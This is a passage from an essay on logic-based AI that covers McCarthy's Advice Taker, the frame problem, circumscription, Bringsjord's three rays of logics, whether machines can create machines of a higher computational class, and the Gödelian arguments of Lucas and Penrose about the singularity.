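- walkable(home), drivable(county)
- want(at(I, airport))

It also has three rules. If a place is walkable, I can walk between any two points in it. If a place is drivable and I am at the car there, I can drive to anywhere else in it. If I go somewhere, I will then be there.

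The desk and the car are both at home, and home is walkable, so I can walk from the desk to the car. Once I am at the car, I can drive from home to the airport, because both are in the county and the county is drivable. I will then be at the airport, which is the goal. The machine outputs the first step of this plan, do(go(desk, car, walking)).

The knowledge about getting to airports is all in the sentences, not in a procedure, and the part of the program that draws inferences would work just as well on sentences about cooking. If somebody adds that a bus runs from the house to the airport, and that people can travel by bus, the machine can derive a second plan. The person giving this advice needs to know almost nothing about the program or what it already contains. To make the same change in a conventional program, a programmer would have to find and rewrite the relevant code. McCarthy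 therefore thought that people could improve such a system repeatedly without rebuilding it.

The sentences can also describe the machine itself. If one of them states that the machine does not know whether the road is open, the machine can infer that it should telephone before leaving. If others describe how it chooses which inferences to try, people can give it advice about that too. One of McCarthy's requirements was that nearly every aspect of the machine's behaviour should be improvable, including the mechanism that does the improving. This is close to recursive self-improvement, although in McCarthy's version the improvements come, at least at first, from people who tell the machine things.

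The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, objected that "walk to your car" did not follow from the premises in any serious sense, because it might be cheaper to call a taxi, or better to cancel the trip. He had a point, since the derivation shows only that walking to the car is one way to begin if nothing goes wrong. Most of the later difficulties of logic-based AI come from that condition.

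### From Leibniz to Bringsjord

The ambition behind logic-based AI is older than computers. In the seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped for a universal language that could express all knowledge, and a calculus for reasoning in it. Two philosophers who disagreed would then say "let us calculate". Leibniz did not think such a calculus would give a machine a mind. He wrote that if we could enlarge a thinking machine and walk into it like a mill, we would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception.

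The Logic Theorist, a 1956 program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It worked largely backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "if A then B" and then tried to prove A. It used rules of thumb to decide which attempts were worth making, and it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. Newell and Simon were mainly interested in how people solve problems, and logic was a convenient subject for studying this. McCarthy wanted to use logic more broadly, as the language in which a machine would store everything it knew about the world.

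McCarthy still wanted this almost fifty years later. In *The Future of AI*, his 2005 manifesto, he wrote that human-level AI would come but almost certainly needed new ideas. He thought it might therefore take five years or five hundred, but was inclined to bet on the 21st century. He also complained that many researchers had redefined the field around easier goals.

The most persistent defender of the programme since then has been Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. His 2008 manifesto argued that logic-based AI should become a separate field. He and his colleague Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu wrote the *Artificial Intelligence* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The entry notes that AI and philosophy overlap in subjects such as planning, probability and reasoning about obligation, and that some philosophers carry out AI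 research as philosophy. Like Leibniz, Bringsjord thinks that logic can produce machines that behave intelligently, but denies that they will have minds.

### Change, exceptions and common sense

After I walk to the car, the car is still at home and the airport is still in the county, but the Advice Taker cannot deduce this from its rules. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this as the frame problem in 1969. With 100 possible actions and 200 facts that might change, there are 20,000 pairs of an action and a fact, and for most of them somebody has to write a sentence to state that the action does not change the fact.

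Raymond Reiter showed in 1991 that one rule for each kind of fact is often enough to do this. For example, I am at a place after an action if the action was going there, or if I was already there and the action was not going somewhere else. Two hundred rules of this sort replace the 20,000 sentences. They also stop the machine from concluding that I am at the desk and at the car at the same time.

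Exceptions are harder to handle, because nobody can list all the ways a car might fail to start. McCarthy's answer was circumscription, which restates the rule as "the car will start unless something about it is abnormal" and assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. If the facts include nothing wrong with the car, the machine concludes that it will start. If you then add that the battery is dead and that a dead battery is abnormal, the machine withdraws the conclusion. Ordinary deduction cannot do this, because anything that follows from a set of premises still follows when you add more. McCarthy's draft *Circumscription Induction* (1978) applies the same idea to objects, since people and programs must often "jump to the conclusion" that the known objects are the only ones that matter.

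In the mid-1980s, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published a simple story that the method could not handle. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. Facts normally persist, so each change counts as an abnormality. In the obvious version, the gun stays loaded and Fred dies, which is one abnormality. In another, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives, which is also one abnormality, so the machine cannot choose between them by minimizing abnormalities. Other logicians found repairs, including Reiter's rules, but McDermott, who had been a prominent logicist, gave up on the programme. He argued in 1987 that too little of everyday thought is deduction. He later objected to Chalmers that a series of improvements may converge.

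Logic-based systems also have trouble with uncertainty, because deduction preserves truth much better than it preserves high probability. If a plan depends on twenty independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Markov logic networks address this by giving each formula a numerical weight, while other systems use grades of belief. RAIR Lab's *Publication List* (2022), from Bringsjord's group at RPI, includes a 2017 system of "strength factors" for uncertain statements about what agents know and believe, and later work on conclusions that a machine can withdraw. These systems let logic deal with more than certainties, but somebody still has to provide the numbers and the knowledge.

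Providing the knowledge turned out to be the hardest part. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, but after four decades and tens of millions of sentences it had not produced the general common sense he wanted. Large language models have meanwhile learned a great deal of common sense from ordinary text, and they can take advice in plain English, which is what McCarthy wanted from the Advice Taker. A logicist can fairly reply that nobody can read a model's beliefs off its internal numbers, or check the steps between what someone told it and what it did. This reply supports using logic to make machines trustworthy much more than it supports the claim that machines need logic to become intelligent.

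### Two logicists and the future

In 2006, Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. Its organiser, James Moor, asked five participants in the original 1956 workshop whether human-level AI would arrive within the next fifty years. McCarthy said yes, while Trenchard More said no and added that he might take the effort more seriously once his computer could discuss mathematical problems with him.

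McCarthy's answer covers only the first of Chalmers's premises, since a machine at human level might still be unable to start an intelligence explosion. But nothing in McCarthy's approach ruled out an explosion, and a machine whose mechanism for improvement can itself be improved seems a natural candidate to start one. Bringsjord, who uses much the same tools, rejects the singularity completely.

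In Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), Bringsjord describes chess as a game that a fixed algorithm can solve completely. Most of what we admire in human thought, such as creativity, has no known algorithm of that kind, so in his view we can learn little about it from success at chess. Such an algorithm for chess exists in principle, but no computer has ever run it to the end, because there are too many positions. Deep Blue won with an incomplete search and a rough method of judging positions. Machines evidently do not need a complete algorithm to play better than any person, so the lack of one for creative work does not show that they will do it badly.

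Bringsjord's deeper reason is that people process information in ways no Turing machine can match, as he and Michael Zenzen argued in *Superminds* (2003). A diagram from the book places chess and Go below this "Turing limit", along with swimming and flying, as things that animals do, and shows persons extending above it. If that is right, an ordinary computer cannot reach human level however good its logic is, and Bringsjord argues further that it could not create a machine of a higher computational class either. McCarthy, by contrast, assumed that a program could do whatever people do when they think. Logic-based AI does not by itself settle this disagreement about the human mind.

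The burden of proof seems to be on Bringsjord to show that some thinking can't be computed. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) treats AI as the study of how much of thinking is computable, and points out that only a mathematical or logical argument could prove that some of it isn't. Such proofs exist for other problems. For example, there is a generally accepted proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. No comparable argument about human thought has won general agreement. Rapaport was writing the "yes" side of a planned debate book, and Bringsjord was to write the "no" side.

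### The three rays

Bringsjord's view of the singularity also includes a scheme for arranging formal logics. In *What Does Watson 2.0 Tell us About the Philosophy, Theory, & Future*, presented at an Oxford conference in September 2013, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2013) placed these logics as points along three rays and asked where various kinds of AI belong. They limited the scheme to systematic thought, such as mathematics, physics and economics, excluding poetry, music and drama.

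| Ray | Logics on it | An example of what they can express |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | propositional logic, description logics, the logics of the semantic web, other fragments of first-order logic | "Every parent has a child" |
| 2 | first-order and second-order logic, and logics of time, belief and obligation | "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket" |
| 3 | infinitary logics | "Ann is Bob's parent, or his grandparent, or his great-grandparent", and so on without end |

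Propositional logic, the simplest of these, deals only with whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". First-order logic adds "for all" and "there is", applied to individual things, and second-order logic applies them to sets of things as well. For many of the logics on Ray 1, a computer can always determine in finite time whether a conclusion follows. In first-order logic, a program that lists every possible proof will eventually find a proof of the conclusion if one exists, but may search forever if none does. For second-order logic, under its standard interpretation, no mechanical set of rules can even generate all the valid conclusions.

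In return, the stronger logics can define concepts that first-order logic cannot, such as "ancestor". Starting from "parent", first-order logic can define a grandparent as a parent of a parent, and a great-grandparent in the same way, but no single first-order formula can define "ancestor", which covers every number of generations. In second-order logic, Ann is Bob's ancestor if she belongs to every set that contains Bob's parents and the parents of each of its own members. On Ray 3, the logic L_ω1ω defines "ancestor" more directly by joining infinitely many clauses with "or", one for each number of generations.

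Ray 2 also contains the system that Bringsjord's laboratory uses most, the deontic cognitive event calculus, which combines time, belief and obligation. One use is the false-belief test that psychologists give to young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look, a machine must represent both that the marble is in the box and that Sally believes it is in the basket, without treating the two as a contradiction. Other uses on the slides include ethically correct robots and simulations of business.

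In the laboratory's most striking example, a program starts from the liar paradox, "this statement is a lie", and reaches Gödel's incompleteness theorem by analogy with a story about an islander's beliefs. Let s be the sentence "he does not believe s", and suppose that he believes only truths. If he believed s, then s would be true, so he would not believe it, which is a contradiction. He therefore doesn't believe s, which makes s true, so he doesn't believe its negation either. Replacing "he believes" with "Peano arithmetic proves" gives a sentence that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute. The derivation is elegant, though the story already contains most of the idea behind the theorem.

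Watson, the IBM system that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, appears on Ray 1 as "UIMA output", named after the software framework it used to label passages of text. For example, one formula on the slides labels certain texts in a medical database "skin cancer". IBM gave a copy of Watson to RPI, where RAIR Lab has tried to move it from retrieving recorded answers to reasoning them out on the spot, which the laboratory considers necessary for earning a college degree.

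Bringsjord and Govindarajulu then ask what happens to Good and Chalmers's argument if AI stays on a single ray. The slides show "False!" once for Ray 1 and twice each for Ray 2 and Ray 3, without giving reasons. The following reconstruction relies on the map and on Bringsjord's view of human beings, and involves some guesswork.

A machine on Ray 1 cannot express what an ordinary person understands about ancestors or about Sally, so it is not at human level, and Chalmers's first premise fails. If we call such machines "AI" anyway, the second premise fails instead, because better machines of the same kind would not surpass us. A machine on Ray 2 might handle ancestors and Sally, but Bringsjord believes that people also reason on Ray 3, which would again leave the machine below human level and unable to surpass it. Ray 3 would be high enough, but he doubts that people, or machines on the lower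 rays, could build a machine on that ray.

The case against Ray 1 is fairly convincing for a machine confined to it, but the case against Ray 2 is much weaker. Chalmers requires only that "AI" match the average human, and he judges this by behaviour. The average human does not appear to use infinitely long sentences. Even mathematicians who work with infinitary logic write finite descriptions of infinite sentences. A computer can manipulate the same descriptions, and the laboratory has had computers check infinitary proofs this way. To put people on Ray 3 and computers below it, Bringsjord needs to show that people do more than manipulate finite descriptions.

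It is also hard to say which ray a machine is on. Digital chips consist largely of gates that compute "and", "or" and "not", the operations of propositional logic, yet a program running on those gates can search for proofs in second-order logic. Current AI systems write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant whose logic is far richer than first-order logic, though their makers trained them on examples rather than building them from any logic on the map. So it seems a mistake to infer the limits of a system's reasoning from the notation its parts use.

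The map in Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's slides includes the term "MiniMaxularity" before any of the logics appear, but the slides do not define it. Its meaning is also unclear from the title of a related chapter by Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord, which RAIR Lab lists under 2017 as *The Singularity Business*, with a subtitle that includes the phrase "realistic, fine-grained economics for an AI-infused world". The most natural guess is that the MiniMaxularity is a modest substitute for the singularity, in which machines would reach a maximum within a limited range of abilities without surpassing human intelligence as a whole. That maximum could still be high enough to transform the economy. On that reading, Bringsjord can reject the singularity and still expect AI to change working life enormously.

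### Expressive power as a measure

The hierarchy of logics sorts existing systems, but Bringsjord also offered it as a framework for predicting how people and increasingly intelligent machines will interact, according to 33rd Square's *What Does Watson Tell Us About the Philosophy of AI?* (2013). This second use makes sense only if one assumes that a mind's standing depends on the expressive power of the logics it can reason in.

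Such a ranking leaves some logics unordered. A logic of time and a logic of belief each express things that the other doesn't, so neither is higher. The same is true of some logics on different rays. Second-order logic can express that there are more objects than whole numbers, which L_ω1ω cannot, but L_ω1ω can describe some infinite structures that no second-order sentence can pick out. A machine could therefore be ahead of us on one ray and behind on another.

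One logic is stronger than another if it can express everything the other can and something more. When two logics can be compared this way, the result is unusually solid because it can be proved and doesn't depend on the choice of a numerical scale, unlike Chalmers's chain of improving machines. Expressive power also gives an exact meaning to part of Vinge's distinction between minds that run faster and minds that differ in kind. A machine limited to first-order logic and the word "parent" can list grandparents and great-grandparents a million times faster than we can, but it will still have no formula that means "ancestor".

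## Can a machine create a machine of a higher computational class?

Bringsjord's map ranks logics by what they can express. His argument against the singularity ranks machines in a similar way, by computational class, which means by the problems they can solve if speed and cost don't matter. The argument appeared in 2012 in "Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle", one of the commentaries on Chalmers's paper. The version here follows the summary that Chalmers gave in his reply:

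1. Human-level AI, if it comes, will be at the level of a Turing machine.
2. No machine at the Turing level can create a machine above it.
3. AI++ would have to be above the Turing level.

If all three premises are true, ordinary AI never leads to AI++. The first AI is at the Turing level, and the second premise applies to every generation, so every later machine is at that level too. At least one of Chalmers's own premises must then be false.

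A machine above the Turing level would be a hypercomputer, which computes functions that no Turing machine can. Bringsjord bases another argument on his view that people are hypercomputers. If he is right, and every AI people build is at the Turing level, then no AI will ever match people, and even Chalmers's first premise is false.

The two arguments are less independent than they look. If people are hypercomputers, a machine far more intelligent than people would presumably have to be one too, which supports premise 3. But if people are at the Turing level, it is hard to see why a more intelligent mind would have to exceed that level.

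### The ladder of classes

Computer scientists have defined many classes of machine. Four of them matter here, and each can solve problems that the one before it cannot.

| Class | Resources | A problem that separates it from the class before |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | a fixed number of internal states | (lowest class) |
| Linear-bounded automaton | a tape only as long as the input | Does a text consist of some a's followed by equally many b's? |
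| Turing machine | an unlimited tape | Which linear-bounded automata do not accept their own descriptions? |
| Hypercomputer | for example, infinitely many steps | Will a given program ever stop? |

A finite automaton cannot check whether a string of a's is followed by the same number of b's, because it has a fixed number of states and the string can be any length. Suppose it has ten states and reads each string of a's from one to eleven letters long. At least two of these strings must leave it in the same state. If those are the strings of three and eight a's, it gives the same answer whichever one is followed by three b's, and one of those answers is wrong. A linear-bounded automaton can do the check because it can move back and forth over the text, crossing off one a and one b at a time.

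A linear-bounded automaton has limited tape, so it has a finite number of possible configurations. With 5 states, 2 symbols and 10 squares of tape, there are 5 × 10 × 2¹⁰, or 51,200. If it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever. A Turing machine can therefore simulate the automaton, count its steps and determine whether it accepts a given input, such as its own description. No linear-bounded automaton can accept the descriptions of exactly those linear-bounded automata that do not accept their own descriptions. If one did, it would accept its own description exactly when it did not accept it.

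A similar contradiction shows that no Turing machine can solve the last problem in the table. The usual example of a machine that could solve it is the infinite-time Turing machine, which Joel Hamkins and Andy Lewis described in 2000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the hypercomputers. It has an ordinary finite table of instructions, but it can take infinitely many steps and then continue. To find out whether a program stops, it writes 0 on a spare square, runs the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. After infinitely many steps, it reads the square.

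Nobody has built such a machine, and known physics offers no way to fit infinitely many steps into a finite time.

### Three meanings of "create"

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu restate Chalmers's argument with the words "created by" added to each premise. They complain, fairly, that neither Good nor Chalmers gives a rigorous account of how one class of machines could create a more powerful class. But without defining "create" themselves, they treat it as well known that no computing machine can create one at a higher level. Their example is that "a linear-bounded automaton can't create a Turing machine".

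A simple case shows why the definition matters. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of it on the tape. One that Yurii Rogozhin published in 1996 has only four states and six symbols, so its table has at most 24 entries. Suppose that writing out the table takes 300 characters. A device with 301 states, one for each character and one to stop in, can print the whole table. This device belongs to the lowest class and cannot even check whether a string has as many a's as b's. Yet a technician who follows the printout can build a machine that runs any program, as long as somebody keeps supplying tape.

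Whether the device has created a universal Turing machine depends on which of three things the word means:

- **Describing** a machine means producing a finite specification of it. The device does this for a universal Turing machine. It could do the same for an infinite-time Turing machine, whose table is also finite.
- **Simulating** a machine means giving the same answers as that machine to every input, using only one's own resources. No class of machines can do this for everything in a higher class, since otherwise the higher class would not be higher.
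- **Building** a machine means assembling a physical object that then runs on its own parts and memory. What a builder can assemble depends on materials, skill and the laws of physics, and no theorem about the builder's computational class settles it.

Good's process requires machines that describe better machines and get them built. Computability theorems rule out only the simulation of a higher-class machine by a lower-class one, so they do not establish premise 2 in the sense Bringsjord's argument requires.

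Bringsjord defends the premise in the Mind Matters News interview *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), arguing that theorems about the ceiling on a machine's class would be meaningless if machines could get past it by creating smarter machines and taking the credit. But people build cranes that lift ten tonnes, which nobody can lift, and the limit on human strength is still real because it concerns what people can lift by themselves. Similarly, a theorem about linear-bounded automata concerns what they can compute on their own tape.

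His principle does hold when the maker and the product share the same hardware. If a program writes its own successor and runs it on the same computer, the whole process is a single computation on that computer and cannot exceed the computer's class. A software explosion on ordinary hardware would therefore stay at the Turing level throughout. This would prevent AI++ only if AI++ has to be above the Turing level.

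### When the target is a hypercomputer

People can turn a linear-bounded automaton into a Turing machine just by adding tape whenever it runs out. To build a hypercomputer, they would need a physical process that no Turing machine can simulate, and nobody knows of one that would make a hypercomputer possible.

If no such process exists, nobody will ever build a hypercomputer. Premise 2 is then true, but only because of physics, which would also prevent a brain made of ordinary matter from being a hypercomputer. Bringsjord would therefore have to give up his other argument or hold that the mind is not physical. If such a process does exist, a Turing-level machine with laboratory equipment might find it and build a device that uses it.

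Adding a source of randomness is the closest available way to build a machine of a higher computational class. If radioactive decay is truly random, a computer connected to a Geiger counter can print an endless series of digits that, with probability 1, no Turing machine could print unaided. But this doesn't make the computer a useful hypercomputer. In 1956, Karel de Leeuw and colleagues proved, in effect, that a machine that tosses fair coins cannot reliably solve any yes-or-no problem that an ordinary Turing machine can't.

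A Turing-level builder would also have trouble checking its work. Suppose it has built a box to determine whether programs stop. If the box's answer is that a program stops, the builder can run the program and wait, but waiting can't prove that a program never stops, and in many cases there will be no other check. The builder would have to rely on a physical theory of how the box works. But human engineers at the Turing level would have the same problem, and a device can work even if no one can prove that it does.

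### Chalmers's four replies

Chalmers made four replies to Bringsjord. The most important is that intelligence doesn't depend on computational class. If people are at the Turing level, that one class already contains mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think any human is near the top of it, so there may be plenty of room for AI+ and AI++ without a hypercomputer.

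This seems right, and real computers are even better evidence for it than animals are. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has 128 billion bits, which can be in 2^128,000,000,000 states. That number is huge but finite, so the laptop is, strictly speaking, a finite automaton, like a thermostat. So is every other physical computer with bounded memory, including the largest supercomputer.

Bringsjord could answer that we should ignore the limits on memory and classify the idealised machine, as computer scientists routinely do for good reasons. But then every general-purpose computer is at the Turing level, along with Rogozhin's table of 24 entries. With or without those limits, a home computer from the 1980s is in the same class as the most capable AI system, so computational class cannot rank real machines by intelligence.

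Chalmers also replied that an AI could create a hypercomputer indirectly, if nature contains processes that no Turing machine can simulate. Computability theory limits what an AI can do with its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs, but an AI that could observe and manipulate such processes might send ordinary commands to equipment that assembles the new machine. The reply depends on such processes existing, and Chalmers offers no evidence that they do. However, Bringsjord cannot easily deny that they exist, since he believes that every human being is a hypercomputer.

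Chalmers then questioned that belief, finding no argument for it in Bringsjord's commentary. He also thinks that the arguments from Gödel's theorem Bringsjord has used elsewhere fail, as do those of J. R. Lucas and Penrose. Bringsjord gave Mind Matters News a reason for the belief that doesn't seem to need Gödel's theorem. Algorithms are finite by definition, he said, but people reason about infinite objects. For example, they have discovered that there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than whole numbers.

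As with infinitary logic, the reasoning is finite. Suppose somebody claims to have listed every number between 0 and 1 as a decimal. Write a new decimal whose first digit is 4 if the first number on the list has a 5 there, and 5 otherwise. Choose the second digit the same way, using the second digit of the second number, and so on. The result differs from every number on the list, so the list was incomplete. A short program can apply this rule to any list that another program prints, and a proof assistant can check the argument.

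The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a more careful case. The Church–Turing thesis, the standard view that a Turing machine can carry out every effective procedure, leaves open whether some other kind of information processing can do more. Turing machines can compute only a tiny portion of the functions from whole numbers to whole numbers, and Bringsjord and Govindarajulu conclude that philosophy and psychology should not assume that human intelligence is limited to that portion. They are right about the thesis, but the fact that so few functions are computable is weak evidence about people. Nearly all uncomputable functions have no finite description, so nobody could state which one a brain was supposed to be computing.

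It is also unclear what evidence could show that people are hypercomputers. A person answers a finite number of questions in a lifetime, so a finite table could list all the answers, and a Turing machine could store it. Nobody has a way to find such a table in advance, so this does not tell us how to build AI. But Chalmers judges intelligence by behaviour, and a Turing machine could reproduce any finite record of behaviour.

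His last reply was that if people are hypercomputers and also part of nature, some natural process must make them so, and engineers might use the same process in an artificial system. Bringsjord's argument therefore needs the further assumption that people's resources for making AI are limited to the Turing level. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012) make the same assumption in a book chapter, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. They suppose that people are infinite-time Turing machines but that a Turing machine could carry out the process of creating AI.

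This combination is strange because designing machines is one of the more creative things people do, so if human thought exceeds the Turing level anywhere, we would expect it to do so there. And even if no machine can create one of a higher class, hypercomputers could still create other hypercomputers. If people are hypercomputers, as Bringsjord holds, then parents already create them by having children, without knowing how.

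Bringsjord has two possible replies. The first is that what puts people above the Turing level isn't physical. He seems to have some sympathy for this in the 2022 interview, where he cites Descartes and remarks that if a thought were a physical thing, we could chop it in half. His case against AI would then rest on dualism, and computability theory would add little to it.

Bringsjord's other option is to restrict the word "AI" to ordinary computers. The encyclopedia entry does this, on the ground that a field that built anything else "by definition, would not be AI". This makes the assumption true, but it no longer supports his conclusion. If engineers did learn to build artificial hypercomputers, an intelligence explosion among those machines would matter just as much, even if they were not called AI.

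### Whether only speed is left

Bringsjord's best reply is to ask what the supposed gain in intelligence would be. All universal machines can compute the same functions if they have enough time and memory. If AI++ is in the same class as we are, it can apparently differ from us only in speed and memory. He told Mind Matters News that speed is not intelligence. Nobody admires Aristotle for founding logic quickly, and Picasso's speed doesn't make him a better painter than Rembrandt.

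Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello demand that anyone who predicts AI+ specify which functions it will compute that people cannot. They found no such account in the writings of people who expect the singularity. The demand has some force against Chalmers, who assumed in 2010 that speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent.

But the demand would also imply that people don't differ in intelligence. A patient clerk with written instructions and unlimited time and paper can carry out any algorithm, so the clerk could compute every computable function that Einstein could. They differ in the methods they can find for themselves, which a list of computable functions does not show.

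A better method can let the same computer answer the same question far faster. To find out whether a 40-digit number is prime, a computer can try dividing it by every number up to its square root, which may take 10²⁰ divisions, or about 3,000 years at a billion a second. A test that Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed in the 1970s needs only a few thousand multiplications, and the chance that it mistakes a given composite number for a prime is below one in a trillion. A machine that regularly found methods this much better than ours, in every science, would differ from us in far more than clock speed, but it would still be at the Turing level.

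The chapter anticipates part of this reply, namely that a superhuman machine could play better chess, solve larger logical puzzles or get higher scores on intelligence tests. It responds that we would not be much impressed if aliens played perfect chess by running the known exhaustive algorithm on very fast hardware. Perhaps we wouldn't, but in that example the improvement comes entirely from faster hardware, and nobody has had to find a better method.

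In a commentary printed with the chapter, Vinge offered the specification its authors had asked for. He proposed taking a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone, and running it much faster. The result would be weakly superhuman in the sense of his 1993 paper, and Vinge considers this goal as specific as the Turing test. He thinks the hard part is accepting that a mind equal to ours could run on a computer at all.

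The demand is still partly reasonable when applied to Vinge's strong superhumanity, which he admitted he could not describe precisely. So a critic can fairly ask how we would recognise a strongly superhuman machine, but this doesn't show that nobody can build one.

### Belief in the singularity as faith

The chapter's main charge is that people who expect the singularity do so on faith. Fideism, which philosophers associate with Søren Kierkegaard, is the view that one ought to hold certain beliefs with little or no evidence, or even against it. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello compare the singularity with the miracles in the Christian creeds, though they do not call it supernatural. They think both are momentous events that nobody has seen and that lie far from us in time, and they give the singularity a century to arrive.

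They distinguish three ways of believing in events of this kind. A rationalist needs a logically valid argument whose premises are at least probable. An empiricist must have perceived the event or being directly, though some deduction from that perception is allowed. A fideist believes without meeting either standard.

Rationalism comes in three strengths, based on a scale of certainty by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm:

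| Version | What the premises must be | Example of a proposition at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | certain | 1 = 1 |
| Moderate | evident | there is a cup on the table in front of me |
| Weak | probable | something a rational person would bet on |

Chisholm placed "beyond reasonable doubt", roughly the standard for a criminal conviction, between "evident" and "probable". The chapter takes a strongly rationalist view, on which a person should believe in such an event only given an outright proof.

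They then apply the test to Chalmers's argument, which they accept as logically valid. They show that its first premise is not certain by describing a consistent situation in which it is false, where people are infinite-time Turing machines and the process of making AI is at the Turing level. This works, but one can just as easily describe a consistent situation in which the sun does not rise tomorrow. Their example refutes only the claim to have proved the singularity from pure logic, which Chalmers did not make.

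They argue that the premise isn't evident by pointing to what machines could do at the time. In 2012, they wrote that a sharp toddler could converse far better than any computer, and that no machine could take the mathematical specification of a function and write a program to compute it, even for exercises from an introductory course. In the same volume, Vinge answered that the programming task sounded feasible with the computers of the day. Language models now routinely hold conversations and write such programs, although no system could write a program for every function, since some functions that mathematicians can specify can't be computed by any program.

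In an earlier abstract of the chapter, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) counted observations of this kind as evidence against the singularity. If machines' failure to talk as well as a toddler was evidence against it, their later success at conversation should count at least a little in its favour. The abstract also dismissed belief in the singularity as "a religious view of the lowest order", while the chapter allows that it may still happen.

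That leaves weak rationalism, which only requires each premise to be probable. The authors thought people were unlikely to produce AI because, more than two thousand years after Aristotle's first work on formal reasoning, machines with very fast hardware still could not solve problems as well as a mediocre novice programmer. They conceded that "this isn't much of an argument" and relied instead on their demand for a list of superhuman functions, so the weaknesses of that demand also weaken the charge of fideism.

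Even if the evidence for the singularity is poor, most believers seem mistaken rather than fideist. In a forum thread, *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a commenter pointed out that a fideist thinks he doesn't need evidence, whereas people who expect the singularity usually think they need it and have it. The chapter's own definition supports the commenter, because it makes fideism a view about what one ought to believe without evidence. Kurzweil, who offers hundreds of curves as evidence, plainly doesn't hold that view.

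The empiricist test is also a poor fit for forecasts, because nobody can perceive a future event and so no forecast can pass. Vinge objected that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics either. He suggested considering several scenarios and watching for signs of which one is coming true.

Weak rationalism is too lenient for an argument with several steps. If each of Chalmers's three premises has a 60% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.6³, or about 22%, so a believer could meet the standard and still probably be wrong. Each premise needs a probability of about 80% to make the conclusion more likely than not.

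The first premise would come closer to that level if a machine did as well as an average person across nearly all intellectual work, including tasks unlike those in its training. The second would come closer if machines improved steadily past the best human performance without slowing at the human level. The third, Thorstad's main target, needs measurements of machines that do AI research, to show whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. None of this evidence would depend on the machine's computational class.

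## Gödel's theorem and ranking reasoners by what they can prove

Ranking reasoners by what they can prove can distinguish machines in the same computational class. For example, a program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic proves less than one that also takes the Gödel sentence G as an axiom.

Two arguments that bear on the singularity use such rankings. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that people rank above every machine, so no computer could reach human level. The mathematician Samuel Alexander argued that under certain conditions a machine must rank below its maker, so an intelligence explosion could not begin.

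### Lucas's argument and the question of consistency

Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, thought that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines. In outline, Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, argued as follows:

1. A machine is a concrete instance of a formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence G(F) that the machine cannot prove.
3. We can see that G(F) is true.
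4. This works for every machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

The trouble is in step 3. G(F) is true only if F is consistent, so we can see only the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true", which F can also prove. To assert G(F) outright, we would have to know that F is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, pointed out that if some sound formal system (one that proves only truths) did capture our reasoning, we should expect to be unable to see that it is consistent. The system might be as complicated as the brain, and we have no reason to think we can judge the consistency of every system we are shown.

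Even an expert can be wrong about whether a system he designed is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system meant to derive arithmetic from logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, which is true only if the system does not prove it. So the Gödel sentence of Frege's system is false. If Frege had known Gödel's method before he heard from Russell, he would have concluded that this sentence was true, because he believed his system was consistent.

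Penrose was more careful than Lucas. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he concluded only that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this conclusion, but it allows that we use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. Penrose found that implausible because he thought we could look at the algorithm's axioms and rules and would surely find each of them valid. Chalmers replied that a simulation of a whole brain would not have neat axioms and rules. Logicians can convert such a program into a system of axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the original program.

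Penrose also doubted that natural selection could have produced such an algorithm. It would have to handle mathematics that goes beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and our ancestors had no use for that mathematics. He thought evolution had favoured a general ability to understand. That seems reasonable, but a computable general ability to learn and reason would have been just as useful to our ancestors.

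### Penrose's second argument

Penrose's book also contains an argument that does not require examining F. Chalmers thought most commentators had missed it, and Penrose (1996) restated it in a reply to nine of them in the journal *Psyche*. In this argument, "I am F" is short for "F contains every method of proof that human mathematicians could in principle use".

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Our methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. The system F′, which is F with the extra axiom "I am F", is then sound too.
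3. F′ therefore has a Gödel sentence G(F′) that is true but that F′ cannot prove.
4. I have just worked out that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. I did this by human reasoning, so F can do it as well. F′ can add "I am F" and so prove G(F′).
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F is.

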